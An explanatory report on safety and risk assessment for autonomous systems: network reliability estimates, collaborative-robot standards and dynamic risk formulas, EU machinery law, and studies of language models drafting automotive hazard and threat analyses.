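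The method depends on every input in a cell having the same correct label. Earlier research on image collections supports this for small cells, because images of different classes were well separated. But Dong and colleagues estimate the separation from the images they have, and two new images from different classes could be closer together, so they recommend repeating the estimate as data arrive. For the vehicle, they removed images containing more than one kind of object, although an inspection robot would ordinarily encounter such scenes, for example a gas canister beside a pipe.

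Cells without recorded data are a more serious problem, because nobody has labelled anything in them. Dong and colleagues have the network classify random inputs from such a cell and treat the most common answer as correct. If the network is wrong throughout the cell, the method records no errors. The regions a safety team most needs to find are those where the network performs very badly, and Dong and colleagues accept that their method fails there. They suggest paying people to label inputs from these regions.

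The vehicle's images have too many possible cells to test them all. Each image consists of 196,608 numbers, so splitting each number's range in half would already produce 2 to the power of 196,608 cells. Dong and colleagues therefore use another network to compress each image to eight numbers, estimate the profile from those, and test only a sample of cells around recorded images. This makes the calculation feasible, but it no longer covers scenes that nobody has recorded. The compression also blurs the background. If it removes the murkiness of the water, the profile may not distinguish the fjord from the estuary.

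The profile is uncertain too. Developers often collect equal numbers of images of each object so that the network learns them all, but a working vehicle may pass a hundred pipes for every gas tank. The underwater images also came from a simulator. ISO's *Autonomous underwater vehicles* (2026), a standard on their risk and reliability, highlights simulation and virtual testing, but a simulated pool contains only the mud and weed that its designers included.

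*More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026), a paper on teams of language models, treats the profile as uncertain instead of fixing each share. A similar approach would suit the estuary. If overgrown objects make up between 10 and 30 per cent of the images, and the share of clean objects in murky water changes to compensate, the failure probability lies between 2.2 and 3.8 per cent. An operator could use the higher figure until a survey narrows the range.

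Records from operation can improve the estimate if they are detailed enough. Salako and Muhammad give the example of a car's safety monitor that made four errors in 50,000 decisions, intervening needlessly twice and missing a danger twice. They show that even a deliberately cautious calculation can produce dangerously optimistic results if the log counts errors without recording their type. The underwater vehicle's log should likewise record whether a pipe was mistaken for a barrel or a barrel for a pipe.

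The profile can also change after the assessment. Weed may cover more of a structure in September than during a survey in April. Dong and colleagues suggest updating the profile from images the vehicle records while working and using software to detect sudden changes. Neither step requires labels, because the profile depends only on which images occur. Error rates do require labels, so if the vehicle begins to meet objects unlike those in its dataset, people have to label some of the new images before the team can calculate a reliable figure.

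## Robots working beside people: updating the risk during operation

When a factory robot hands parts to a worker, the danger changes with every movement either of them makes. Engineers normally rate such a task once, before the robot starts work, and assume the worst case. A method from 2025 continuously recalculates the danger from the robot's speed, the worker's distance from it, and which way the worker's head is turned.

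### The risk graph

ISO 12100, the basic standard for machine safety, gives the usual procedure. The designer defines what the machine is for, who will be near it and how they might misuse it, then lists the hazards. For each hazard, the designer estimates the risk from the severity and probability of harm and decides whether it is acceptable. If it isn't, the first choice is to change the design to remove or reduce the hazard. Guards and protective devices come next, and warnings last. The designer then repeats the assessment, because a guard can create a new hazard.

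Many protective devices depend on a control system, such as a sensor that slows a robot arm when someone approaches. ISO 13849-1, the standard for these systems, has a risk graph that determines how reliable the system must be. The graph is a decision tree with three questions:

- Severity: would the injury be slight (S1), or permanent or fatal (S2)?
- Frequency: are people exposed seldom and briefly (F1), or often or for long periods (F2)?
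- Avoidance: could they get out of the way under some conditions (P1), or hardly ever (P2)?

The answers determine the required performance level, which ranges from a (lowest) to e (highest). The level starts at a, rises by two if the injury would be serious, and rises by one each for frequent exposure and poor chances of avoidance. Level d allows fewer than one dangerous failure per million hours on average, and level e fewer than one per ten million. The graph resembles the ASIL table for cars but has only two classes for each factor.

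Suppose an arm brings a worker a sharp metal bracket every two minutes, moving at up to 1 m/s. A safety function slows the arm when the worker is close. If that function fails, the bracket could hit the worker's eye, so the designer rates the injury as serious (S2). The standard's guidance treats exposure more than once every 15 minutes as frequent, so the designer chooses F2. At full speed, the arm crosses the last half metre in half a second, too fast for someone looking elsewhere to avoid it, so the designer chooses P2. The safety function therefore needs performance level e. The rows below show how changes to the task affect the rating.

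| Change | S | F | P | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 2 | 2 | e |
| The arm is slow enough for the worker to step back | 2 | 2 | 1 | d |
| The worker comes near only once a shift, for a minute | 2 | 1 | 2 | d |
| The part is light, soft and rounded | 1 | 2 | 2 | c |
| The part is soft and the arm is slow | 1 | 2 | 1 | b |

The graph has no input for whether the worker is watching at a particular moment, so if the worker might look away, the designer has to choose P2 for the whole shift.

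### How hard a robot may touch a person

ISO 10218 applies the general procedure to industrial robots. Earlier editions required safety functions in general to meet level d and tolerate a single fault. According to the machine safety company IBF Solutions, the 2025 edition largely abandons this rule. It lists a default level for each safety function, and the designer can adopt the default or carry out a comprehensive risk assessment. ANSI's *ISO 10218-1:2025* adds that the new edition divides robots into two classes and specifies a maximum-force test for Class I robots.

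The 2025 edition also incorporates requirements for robots that share a workspace with people, which The Robot Report traces to an earlier specification, ISO/TS 15066. That specification limits how hard a robot may press on each part of the body. Sustained force may not exceed 140 newtons on the hand or 65 on the face. A brief impact on the hand may reach twice the sustained limit, but the specification allows no such impact on the face. Pressure has separate limits, because a narrow edge hurts more than a flat plate pushed with the same force. The bracket would probably exceed the pressure limit before the force limit.

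To convert a force limit into a speed, the specification treats the collision as a mass hitting a spring:

v = F / √(μk)

F is the permitted force and k is the stiffness of the body part. The combined mass μ follows from 1/μ = 1/m₁ + 1/m₂, where m₁ is the effective mass of the body part and m₂ is that of the arm. With an effective arm mass of 20 kg and the specification's values for the body, the arm may hit a free hand at about 1.3 m/s but a chest at only 0.5 m/s. The hand's limit is higher because a hand is light and the arm pushes it aside, while a chest has the weight of the upper body behind it. If the arm could hit either, the designer has to use the lower speed throughout.

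### Applying guide words to diagrams

ISO 10218-1 does not cover healthcare, consumer or underwater robots (ISO, 2025). One healthcare robot, MIRAS, is a motorised walking frame for elderly people with gait and orientation problems. It helps patients stand up, walk and sit down, and monitors their heartbeat and fatigue. In *Hazard analysis of human–robot interactions with HAZOP–UML*, Jérémie Guiochet describes how analysts searched for its hazards using diagrams in the Unified Modeling Language (UML), a standard notation in software engineering.

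HAZOP-UML uses three kinds of diagram. A use case describes a task and the conditions that must hold before, during and after it. A sequence diagram shows the messages between person and robot in order, including physical ones such as a push on the handles. A state machine shows the robot's operating modes and what makes it switch between them. The analyst applies guide words to each condition, message and transition.

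For example, one condition for standing up is that the robot is in front of the patient. With the guide word "no", the patient tries to stand while the robot is in the wrong place, and may fall. Another condition is that the battery has enough charge to help the patient up and down. With "no", the robot starts lifting and then stops, but the patient will most likely drop back onto the seat. The analyst recommended calculating the worst-case power consumption in advance and using the lowest plausible estimate of the charge. With "other than", the battery is full but the robot reads it as low and does not start, which only confuses the patient.

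| Diagram | Elements | Deviations examined | Deviations with a recommendation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use cases | 45 conditions | 317 | 72 |
| Sequence diagrams | 52 messages | 676 | 85 |
| State machine | 19 transitions | 215 | 161 |

The 1,208 deviations led to 16 hazards. The most frequent, the robot unbalancing the patient and causing a fall, came up 98 times. Another, the robot getting in the way of medical staff during an emergency, came up once, but these counts do not measure how likely each hazard is.

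The 16 hazards found with HAZOP-UML included all six from an earlier workshop between a safety analyst and robotics experts. Use cases and sequence diagrams each revealed hazards that the other missed. The state machine added no hazards but led to further recommendations. One analyst did most of the work and experts checked it. The analysis took less than half a month for each of the three robots in the paper, which is little time for a HAZOP.

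The tables have a column for severity, but Guiochet considers likelihood usually too complex or impossible to estimate at this stage. The diagrams also leave out environmental conditions such as lighting, which can change the deviations and their consequences.

### Calculating danger from moment to moment

Katranis, Plahl and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Risk Assessment for Human-Robot Collaboration Using a Heuristics-based Approach*, start from a 1981 definition by Kaplan and Garrick, who describe risk as a set of triplets:

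R = {⟨sᵢ, pᵢ, xᵢ⟩}

Here sᵢ is a scenario, pᵢ its probability and xᵢ its consequence. For the bracket, a triplet might be the arm hitting a worker who has turned away, the chance of this happening in a year, and an eye injury.

Katranis and colleagues keep the scenario, drop the consequence, and replace the probability with a measure of how dangerous the situation is at that moment. They calculate three indicators, each between 0 and 1.

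The first depends on the distance d between person and robot:

r₁ = e^(−α(d − d_min))

It is 1 at or below the minimum safe distance d_min and 0 beyond the robot's reach. A larger α makes it fall more steeply in between. d_min must be at least the robot's speed multiplied by its stopping time, but this bound doesn't account for the person's movement. Someone walking at 1.6 m/s covers another 0.8 metres in half a second, so a designer should set d_min well above the bound.

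The second indicator combines the robot's speed v with its direction:

r₂ = ¾ × ((v − v_min) / (v_max − v_min))² + ¼ × (1 + cos θ) / 2

The angle θ is 0 when the robot moves straight towards the person. The indicator is 0 below v_min, which is usually 250 mm/s. It is still 0.75 for a robot moving away at top speed, because the robot might drop or throw what it is carrying.

The third depends on the horizontal angle φ between the direction the person's head is facing and the direction of the robot's gripper:

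r₃ = 1 − e^(−(φ/c)²)

The constant c determines how quickly the indicator rises as the head turns away. Head angle is a rough measure of attention, since a worker can face the robot while thinking about something else, or watch it from the corner of an eye.

The total is a weighted average in which the head counts double, to make up for being the only indicator based on human behaviour:

R = (r₁ + r₂ + 2r₃) / 4

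The total is 0 if the robot is slower than v_min or the person is out of reach. (The paper prints the second condition the wrong way round, which would contradict its own distance formula.)

The following examples use a minimum distance of 0.5 metres, a reach of 1.3 metres, a top speed of 1 m/s, α = 3 per metre and c = 45°.

| Worker | Distance | Robot | r₁ | r₂ | r₃ | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
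| Facing the robot | 1.0 m | 0.8 m/s, towards the worker | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0 | 0.22 |
| Turned 90° away | 1.0 m | 0.8 m/s, towards the worker | 0.22 | 0.65 | 0.98 | 0.71 |
| Facing the robot | 0.5 m | 1.0 m/s, towards the worker | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Turned 90° away | 1.2 m | 0.3 m/s, away from the worker | 0.12 | 0.00 | 0.98 | 0.52 |

The method adds the worker's attention to the risk estimate. In the first two rows, the robot and the distance are the same, but the danger value more than triples when the worker looks away. The last two rows show a serious weakness in averaging the three indicators. In the third row, the arm is heading for the worker at full speed and has reached the minimum safe distance, yet the value is slightly lower than in the fourth, where the arm moves slowly away from a distracted worker. This happens because the worker's attention in the third row offsets the worst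 possible distance and speed. Taking the highest of the three indicators would avoid this, as would setting the total to 1 whenever the distance is below the minimum.

The method also leaves out the consequence of a collision, so a foam block and a knife get the same value, as do a blow to the hand and one to the face. Two earlier methods that the paper describes took some of this into account, one by including the arm's effective inertia and the other by weighting parts of the body. This method's value is better understood as a measure of how close an accident is than as a full estimate of risk, and Katranis and colleagues present it as an input to the later risk estimation.

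### The handover experiment

The experiment used recordings of a UR10, a common industrial arm, passing an object to a worker. The robot makes the same movements in both the safe and dangerous versions. In the safe version, the worker starts out of reach and watches the task, while in the dangerous one the worker stands close from the start and looks away.

As expected, the speed indicator was almost identical in the two recordings and peaked at about 0.55. The distance indicator reached 1 in both, because a handover brings the person within the minimum distance, but it stayed there much longer in the dangerous version. The head indicator differed most, with values near 0 in the safe version and close to 1 almost throughout the dangerous one. With these values, the formula limits the total to about 0.4 in the safe version and 0.9 in the dangerous one.

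This confirms that the formula responds to inattention, but that result was almost guaranteed, because the danger in the dangerous version came from the worker looking away and the indicator with the largest weight measures exactly that. Katranis and colleagues did not compare the values with accidents, near misses or the judgement of safety experts. They report results for only one pair of recordings, although the dataset also covers working on a shared task and working side by side. They also corrected the dataset's automatic labels by hand, which nobody can do while a robot is running.

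They advise against making decisions from the total alone because it does not show where the danger comes from. At a value of 0.5, the robot might need to slow its arm or make a sound to get the worker's attention.

### When the estimate controls the robot

Updating the risk rating during operation can let a robot arm work faster. Suppose a worker is within reach for 10 seconds in every two minutes. Under a fixed worst-case rating, a designer might limit the arm to 0.25 m/s all day. If the arm instead runs at 1 m/s and slows to 0.25 m/s only when the worker is within reach, it averages about 0.94 m/s and does nearly four times as much work. It could also slow down earlier when the worker is looking away.

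Once the robot uses the estimate to choose its speed, the estimate is a safety function and can fail like any other. The worst and simplest failure is for the vision system to miss the worker. The formula then treats the workspace as empty, the danger value drops to 0 and the arm speeds up. Mistaking the back of a head for a face lowers the value by up to 0.5. Delay is also dangerous, because an arm moving at 1 m/s and a person walking towards it at 1.6 m/s close a gap of 1.3 metres, the UR10's entire reach, in half a second.

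The risk graph therefore still applies, but to the estimator. If the estimator fails while the arm is moving fast near the worker, the first row of the bracket table applies again, which requires level e. A camera system would have difficulty meeting that level. The permitted failure rate also does not account for the kind of hazard that ISO 21448 covers in cars, such as a working detector that misses someone crouching behind a crate.

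One solution is to have a conventional laser scanner slow or stop the arm at fixed distances, and to let the estimated danger value lower the speed further but never raise it above the scanner's limit. Analysts can use HAZOP-UML to work out the rules for such a safeguard, and Guiochet reports its use as a first step in building independent safety monitors for autonomous robots. The factory loses some speed because the arm also has to slow down near attentive workers.

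### What EU law requires of safety functions that learn

The European Union's Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), replaces a 2006 directive. It applies from 20 January 2027, according to the consolidated text on EUR-Lex. Manufacturers can assess most machines themselves, but an independent body must assess safety components that use machine learning and have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour", as well as machines with such systems built in. The regulation's stated reasons are the systems' dependence on data, opacity, autonomy and connections to other devices.

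The regulation exempts software that cannot learn or evolve and only carries out programmed functions. The three danger formulas would be exempt because they are fixed. It is less clear whether a neural network that finds the worker's head would be exempt if its developers trained it before sale and then froze it, because it no longer evolves but nobody programmed its behaviour. The Law Society of Ireland's *The EU's Machinery Directive is being updated* interprets the regulation's wording as covering AI-based safety systems. A manufacturer could avoid the question by leaving the safety function to the laser scanner. Devices that detect people are on a separate list, for which independent assessment is not always compulsory.

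The regulation also sets technical requirements:

- The risk assessment must cover hazards that could arise as the machine's behaviour evolves in foreseeable ways.
- The machine must not act outside its defined task and movement space.
- Neither the machine nor its operators may change settings or rules in a way that could create a danger, even while the machine is learning.
- The machine must record data on safety decisions, and the data must remain available for a year.
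- It must be possible to correct the machine at any time.

The third requirement limits what a dynamic method can learn while the robot is operating. If the robot gradually raised its threshold for slowing down because nothing had gone wrong so far, it would probably breach this requirement.

In a *Joint industry position*, industry groups asked the European Commission to delay the assessment rules for learning systems by at least 24 months. The European Trade Union Confederation (ETUC) opposed the delay, arguing that the growing use of such machines makes the rules more necessary. EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230*, published in August 2026, still gives the January start date.

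Since July 2026, the main rules for high-risk systems in the EU's AI Act have no longer applied directly to machinery. According to the amending law on EUR-Lex, the Commission must add matching requirements to the Machinery Regulation, and these are to apply by 2 August 2028. EUROGIP points out that the level of protection will depend on what those requirements contain.

### Humanoids and open-ended instructions

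A robot arm bolted to the floor is usually safe once it stops, but a humanoid needs power to stay upright. The Machinery Regulation requires an emergency stop to act as quickly as possible "without creating additional risks", and cutting the power to a humanoid could drop it on someone. If a rigid robot 1.7 metres tall topples over, a rough calculation puts the speed of its head at about 7 m/s when it hits the ground. The danger formulas would give 0 for the same robot while it stands still beside a worker, because they are based on the assumption that a slow robot is harmless.

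Existing standards do not cover industrial robots that balance actively, on legs or wheels. According to the proposal for a new standard, ISO 25785-1, the standard for driverless industrial trucks excludes balancing robots, ISO 10218 does not address the risks of moving around, and the standard for personal care robots does not apply to industry. ISO lists the new standard, which covers these robots, as a committee draft, an early stage at which the text can still change. Novanta's *How global safety standards for humanoid robotics are being built* reports that work began in July 2025 on a three-year timeline, which points to completion in 2028. Work on a European version, which DIN lists as a project, began in January 2026.

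The draft standard concerns how a robot stays upright, whatever software directs it. If that software is a general-purpose AI model that accepts any instruction in ordinary language, the analyst cannot list every use case. A worker might ask the robot to fetch a bracket, hold a ladder or pass a cup of hot coffee, and each task has different hazards. The HAZOP-UML study of the walking frame, by contrast, started from 11 use cases and derived the rest of its analysis from them.

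The distance and speed formulas still work for such a robot, because they do not depend on what planned the movement. But they do not account for the cup being hot, or for the worker on the ladder relying on the robot to keep still. Slowing down or stepping back as that worker comes closer could cause the fall. A manufacturer can restrict the robot to a list of approved tasks and analyse each one, which would also help meet the EU rule about a defined task and movement space, but the robot would then lose much of the flexibility that a general-purpose model is meant to provide.

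## Language models that carry out the hazard analysis

A humanoid robot that accepts any instruction would need far more hazard analysis than a team can easily write by hand. The work is slow even for ordinary products. *AI- and Ontology-Based Enhancements to FMEA for Advanced Systems Engineering* (Younus, Kabir and colleagues, 2025) describes FMEA as labour-intensive and notes that companies often treat it as a compliance exercise. A large language model can fill in an FMEA worksheet in minutes, but the entries are hard to check because two competent teams may produce different worksheets for the same car.

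The SAFARI benchmark, which Wu and colleagues published in September 2026, compares models' answers with analyses from real car projects. Its 3,000 cases all concern the same malfunction, unrequested drive force or torque, and differ only in the situation in which it occurs.

### The two tasks

Each case gives the manoeuvre, road layout, weather, visibility, other road user, the speeds and relative position of the car and that road user, and whether the car has a driver. In the first task, a model describes the hazardous event, the resulting hazard and the persons at risk. In the second, it rates severity, exposure and controllability, which determine the ASIL. It also writes a safety goal and estimates how long the fault can last before it causes harm.

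In one case, a car is slowing down at 40 km/h near an urban junction while a pedestrian or cyclist crosses 33 metres ahead. The engineers assigned S3, E4 and C1, which gives ASIL B. One model assigned C3 instead of C1, which gives ASIL D.

The reference answers come from workshops of certified safety engineers. For the benchmark, two engineers separately reviewed each case and agreed on about 90 per cent of the entries, and a senior engineer settled the rest. The two engineers would probably have agreed less often if they had rated the cases from scratch instead of reviewing existing answers.

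Comparing free text word for word would penalise good answers that were phrased differently, so another language model, Qwen3.6-Max, graded the text from 1 to 5 against the reference answer. Wu and colleagues compared its grades for 180 outputs with those of certified engineers and found rank correlations between 0.81 and 0.95. The model and the engineers therefore put the answers in much the same order, but the model's grades could still be wrong, because a judge that always graded one point too low would get the same correlations.

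### What the nine models achieved

Wu and colleagues tested nine models, including GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V4-Pro. Each model received three similar solved cases as examples. In a second run, it also had to write out its reasoning before answering. The table gives the best result from either run, on scales from 0 to 1.

| Output | Measure | Best result |
|---|---|---|
| Persons at risk | Judge's grade | 1.000 |
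| Safety goal | Judge's grade | 0.557 |
| Hazardous event | Judge's grade | 0.200 |
| Severity | Macro-F1 | 0.514 |
| Exposure | Macro-F1 | 0.318 |
| Controllability | Macro-F1 | 0.216 |
| ASIL | Macro-F1 | 0.261 |
| ASIL | Accuracy | 0.533 |

Macro-F1 prevents a model from scoring well by always choosing the most common class. For each class,

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Precision for a class is the share of the model's answers naming that class that are correct, and recall is the share of the class's real cases that the model finds. Macro-F1 is the plain average of the classes' F1 scores, so a rare class counts as much as a common one. Suppose 60 of 100 cases are QM and the rest are divided among ASIL A, B and C. A program that always answers QM has an accuracy of 0.60. Its F1 is 0.75 for QM and 0 for the other three classes, so its macro-F1 is 0.19.

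Wu and colleagues conclude that models describe hazards plausibly but rate them badly. Their results only partly support the claim about descriptions. A grade of 0.200 for the hazardous event corresponds to 1.8 on the five-point scale. The lists of persons at risk are nearly complete, but each case already specifies the other road user and whether there is a driver, so a model has little to work out.

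Many descriptions lost marks because they omitted context, such as a bend, a slippery surface or the distance to other traffic. In a published example, a model wrote that the car accelerates on a straight urban road and hits the vehicle ahead. It left out the 33-metre gap, which affects whether the driver can react. But the reference description also says the car is going downhill, and the scenario as printed does not mention a slope. If other reference descriptions include details that the models were not given, the low grades are partly unfair.

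### Why a false QM is the dangerous error

If a model rates an event too high, the developer has a reason to question the rating because it leads to unnecessary spending. But a dangerous event rated QM (quality management) gets no safety goal, and people have little reason to look at that row of the hazard analysis again.

With examples alone, the models wrongly gave QM to 14.9 per cent of the cases that engineers had rated ASIL A to C. The share rose to 41.0 per cent with written reasoning. For ASIL C, the highest level in the dataset, it rose from 10.8 to 39.2 per cent.

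Yet accuracy improved with written reasoning in at least six of the nine models, probably because QM is common in SAFARI, so a model that answers QM more often gets more cases right even as it misses more dangerous ones. A company that compared tools by accuracy could therefore buy the one that misses more dangerous cases.

A hazard takes the worst rating among its situations, so a single mistaken D raises the level for the whole hazard, but one false QM in a complete HARA may change nothing. False QMs do the most harm when only one or two situations determine the level, or when a team uses the model to decide which situations to analyze at all.

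### Controllability

In the junction case, the car covers the 33 metres in three seconds. If the driver takes one second to react and then brakes at 8 m/s², the car stops after about 19 metres, which supports C1. But the malfunction also pushes the car forward. If the push adds 3 m/s² throughout, the car needs about 32.5 metres and stops just short of the person. A slightly stronger push would make C1 hard to defend. None of SAFARI's input fields gives the strength of the push, so a model cannot calculate the stopping distance, whereas the engineers in the workshop presumably knew the car.

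When they wrote out their reasoning, all nine models had a macro-F1 below 0.1 for controllability. Always choosing the most common of the four classes would score at least 0.1, because that class must cover at least a quarter of the cases. Random mistakes would not normally produce such low scores, so the models probably apply the scale differently from the engineers. Company rating conventions may explain part of the difference.

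### How far the result holds

Wu and colleagues also wrote a simple program that doesn't use a language model. It rates controllability C2 if the car has no driver or the other road user is closer than a safe distance, and C0 otherwise. It never gives C1 or C3, and every C0 leads to QM, so it isn't suitable for real work. It still did better than 13 of the 18 combinations of model and prompt on controllability, 12 on severity and 5 on ASIL, but worse than all 18 on exposure.

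The exact figure of 0.261 deserves less weight. SAFARI has no cases rated ASIL D, although models sometimes choose that level. If the average includes D as a fifth class with a score of zero, leaving D out would raise the best result to about 0.33. Stronger models have since replaced the ones tested and may do better.

The models had only three examples per case, although SAFARI has 1,600 training cases. A carmaker could train a model on its own past ratings or give it the company's rating guide. This might remove some of the controllability errors, but the model would also learn any recurring mistakes in the old ratings.

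SAFARI also examines only unwanted torque, a classic ISO 26262 fault, so its results provide little evidence about other hazards. It does not test whether a language model can analyse a pedestrian detector that fails at dusk even though no component has malfunctioned.

### A carmaker's trial

Researchers from Volvo Cars and its partners had GPT-4 draft a whole HARA from a description of a function that steers around obstacles (Nouri, Cabrero-Daniel et al., 2024, *Engineering Safety Requirements for Autonomous Driving with Large Language Models*). GPT-4 listed malfunctions and road layouts. An ordinary program combined each malfunction with each layout, because that step has to be complete but requires no creativity. GPT-4 then worked out what could happen in each combination, rated severity and wrote safety goals.

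They chose this function because little about it was public. In an earlier test without instructions, GPT-4 had identified sensible hazards for emergency braking, which is well documented, but not for evasive steering. This casts some doubt on studies that use emergency braking, because a model may repeat an analysis from its training data and appear to have reasoned its way to it. One such study is by Shi, Qi and colleagues (2024), who built a team of language models called *Aegis* for that function.

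Nine experts from three companies reviewed 20 of the hazardous events without knowing who or what had written them, and made 71 comments. One questioned an S2 rating because the car might be travelling at 130 km/h. Another warned that very detailed scenarios could artificially lower the exposure rating. The experts disagreed about whether the analysis had found all the relevant events. GPT-4 had also selected the 20 events, so the experts could not determine what was missing from the full list. After learning that GPT-4 had written the analysis, one of the harshest reviewers said it was "ok to use it as a guide".

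In a second trial, Nouri and colleagues added Volvo's detailed internal instructions, which improved the output considerably. Four members of a HARA team tried the tool and found most safety goals well structured but some irrelevant. One member preferred to receive too many suggestions and discard the bad ones, since a model that filtered its own list might remove something important.

The trial left out the hardest ratings, exposure and controllability. The companion paper *Welcome Your New AI Teammate* (2024) shows that the tool rates only severity, so it cannot produce an ASIL.

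### DefenseWeaver and attacks on vehicles

The evidence for language models is better in security, where testers can try out the attacks a model suggests. *Automating Function-Level TARA for Automotive Full-Lifecycle Security* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool called DefenseWeaver. The user enters the vehicle's components and connections and names a threat, such as disabling the door locks. A search algorithm finds the routes from the entry point to the target. Language models then propose attack steps for each component and join them into an attack tree, a diagram of the ways to reach the attacker's goal. They also score each step on the five feasibility factors of ISO/SAE 21434.

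DefenseWeaver uses details that people tend to overlook. Two of the cars in the test had the same route from the entertainment system to the door controller, but one had outdated encryption software on that route and the other had an exposed debugging port. The tool produced a different attack for each car, while the human experts treated the two cars too similarly.

Seven security experts drew their own trees for six systems and then graded the results from 1 to 4, without grading their own work:

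| Criterion | DefenseWeaver | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 3.62 | 3.43 |
| Lack of repetition | 3.67 | 3.70 |
| Novelty | 2.73 | 1.33 |
| Detail | 3.88 | 2.74 |
| Use of the system description | 3.71 | 2.58 |
| Time per tree | 0.43 minutes | 36 minutes |

Some of these criteria favour software. A tree gets full marks for using 80 per cent of the system description, which is easy for a program but tedious for a person with half an hour. The nearly equal grades for logic are more informative. The experts did not grade the risk ratings separately, so the comparison does not show whether DefenseWeaver is as good at rating attacks as it is at finding them.

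DefenseWeaver's rule for combining attack steps is also questionable. For steps in sequence, it takes the highest score on each factor, so three steps that take a month each count as one month. On the standard's scale, three months score 13 points more than one, which could move an attack from high feasibility to very low. The error makes attacks look easier than they are, which is safer than making them look harder.

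Yang and colleagues report that penetration tests on four car systems confirmed 11 attack paths. In two of these, by their own description, the testers connected to a chip but its protection stopped them from reading it. The other nine attacks worked, which is still strong evidence that the tool's suggestions are useful. The carmaker Xiaomi and the supplier UAES now use DefenseWeaver, which has produced more than 8,200 trees. It depends on people to name the threats, so it will not analyse poisoned training data unless somebody names that threat.

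### What a team can delegate

The evidence supports using language models to suggest hazards, attack paths and wording for safety goals, but a team should expect to discard many of the suggestions. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) cites a study of four earlier models in which only 19 to 37 per cent of the generated HAZOP scenarios were valid.

Siddique argues that the order of work matters because engineers who start from a model's draft spend their time checking it and look less for what it omits. In an illustrative calculation, an engineer alone finds 85 per cent of the safety problems and the model alone finds 65 per cent. Together they find 68 per cent if the engineer reviews the model's draft under time pressure, and 90 per cent if the engineer works first and the model then checks for gaps.

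These percentages are assumed rather than measured, and they depend on how good the model is. Siddique writes that starting from a draft does no harm once the model finds 74 per cent of the problems, but the paper's own formula gives 84 per cent. If the model found 90 per cent, an engineer starting from its draft would do better than an engineer working alone. Until someone measures this for real hazard analyses, having the engineer write a list first is a precaution that takes little effort.

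Engineers should still assign the severity, exposure and controllability ratings. A model can help by listing the speeds, distances and assumptions that affect a rating, and all four Volvo testers used such explanations. Ordinary code can look up the ASIL from the ratings.

The pressure to delegate more work to AI will grow. idw's *Fraunhofer IESE Brings Safety Engineering to Trustworthy AI-Assisted Development of Software-Defined Vehicles* (2026) describes a European project with more than 50 partners that expects AI to support up to 80 per cent of engineering tasks in the long term. Part of the project concerns how engineers can review and correct the AI's results.

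*Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) proposes treating the analysis tool as a safety-relevant system and applying STPA to it. The controllers in that analysis include the language model, the automatic checks on its output, the step that releases the results and the engineer on call. For a HARA tool, one unsafe control action would be releasing a QM rating that nobody has checked. To prevent this, the release step could block every QM rating until an engineer has rated the same event without seeing the model's answer.
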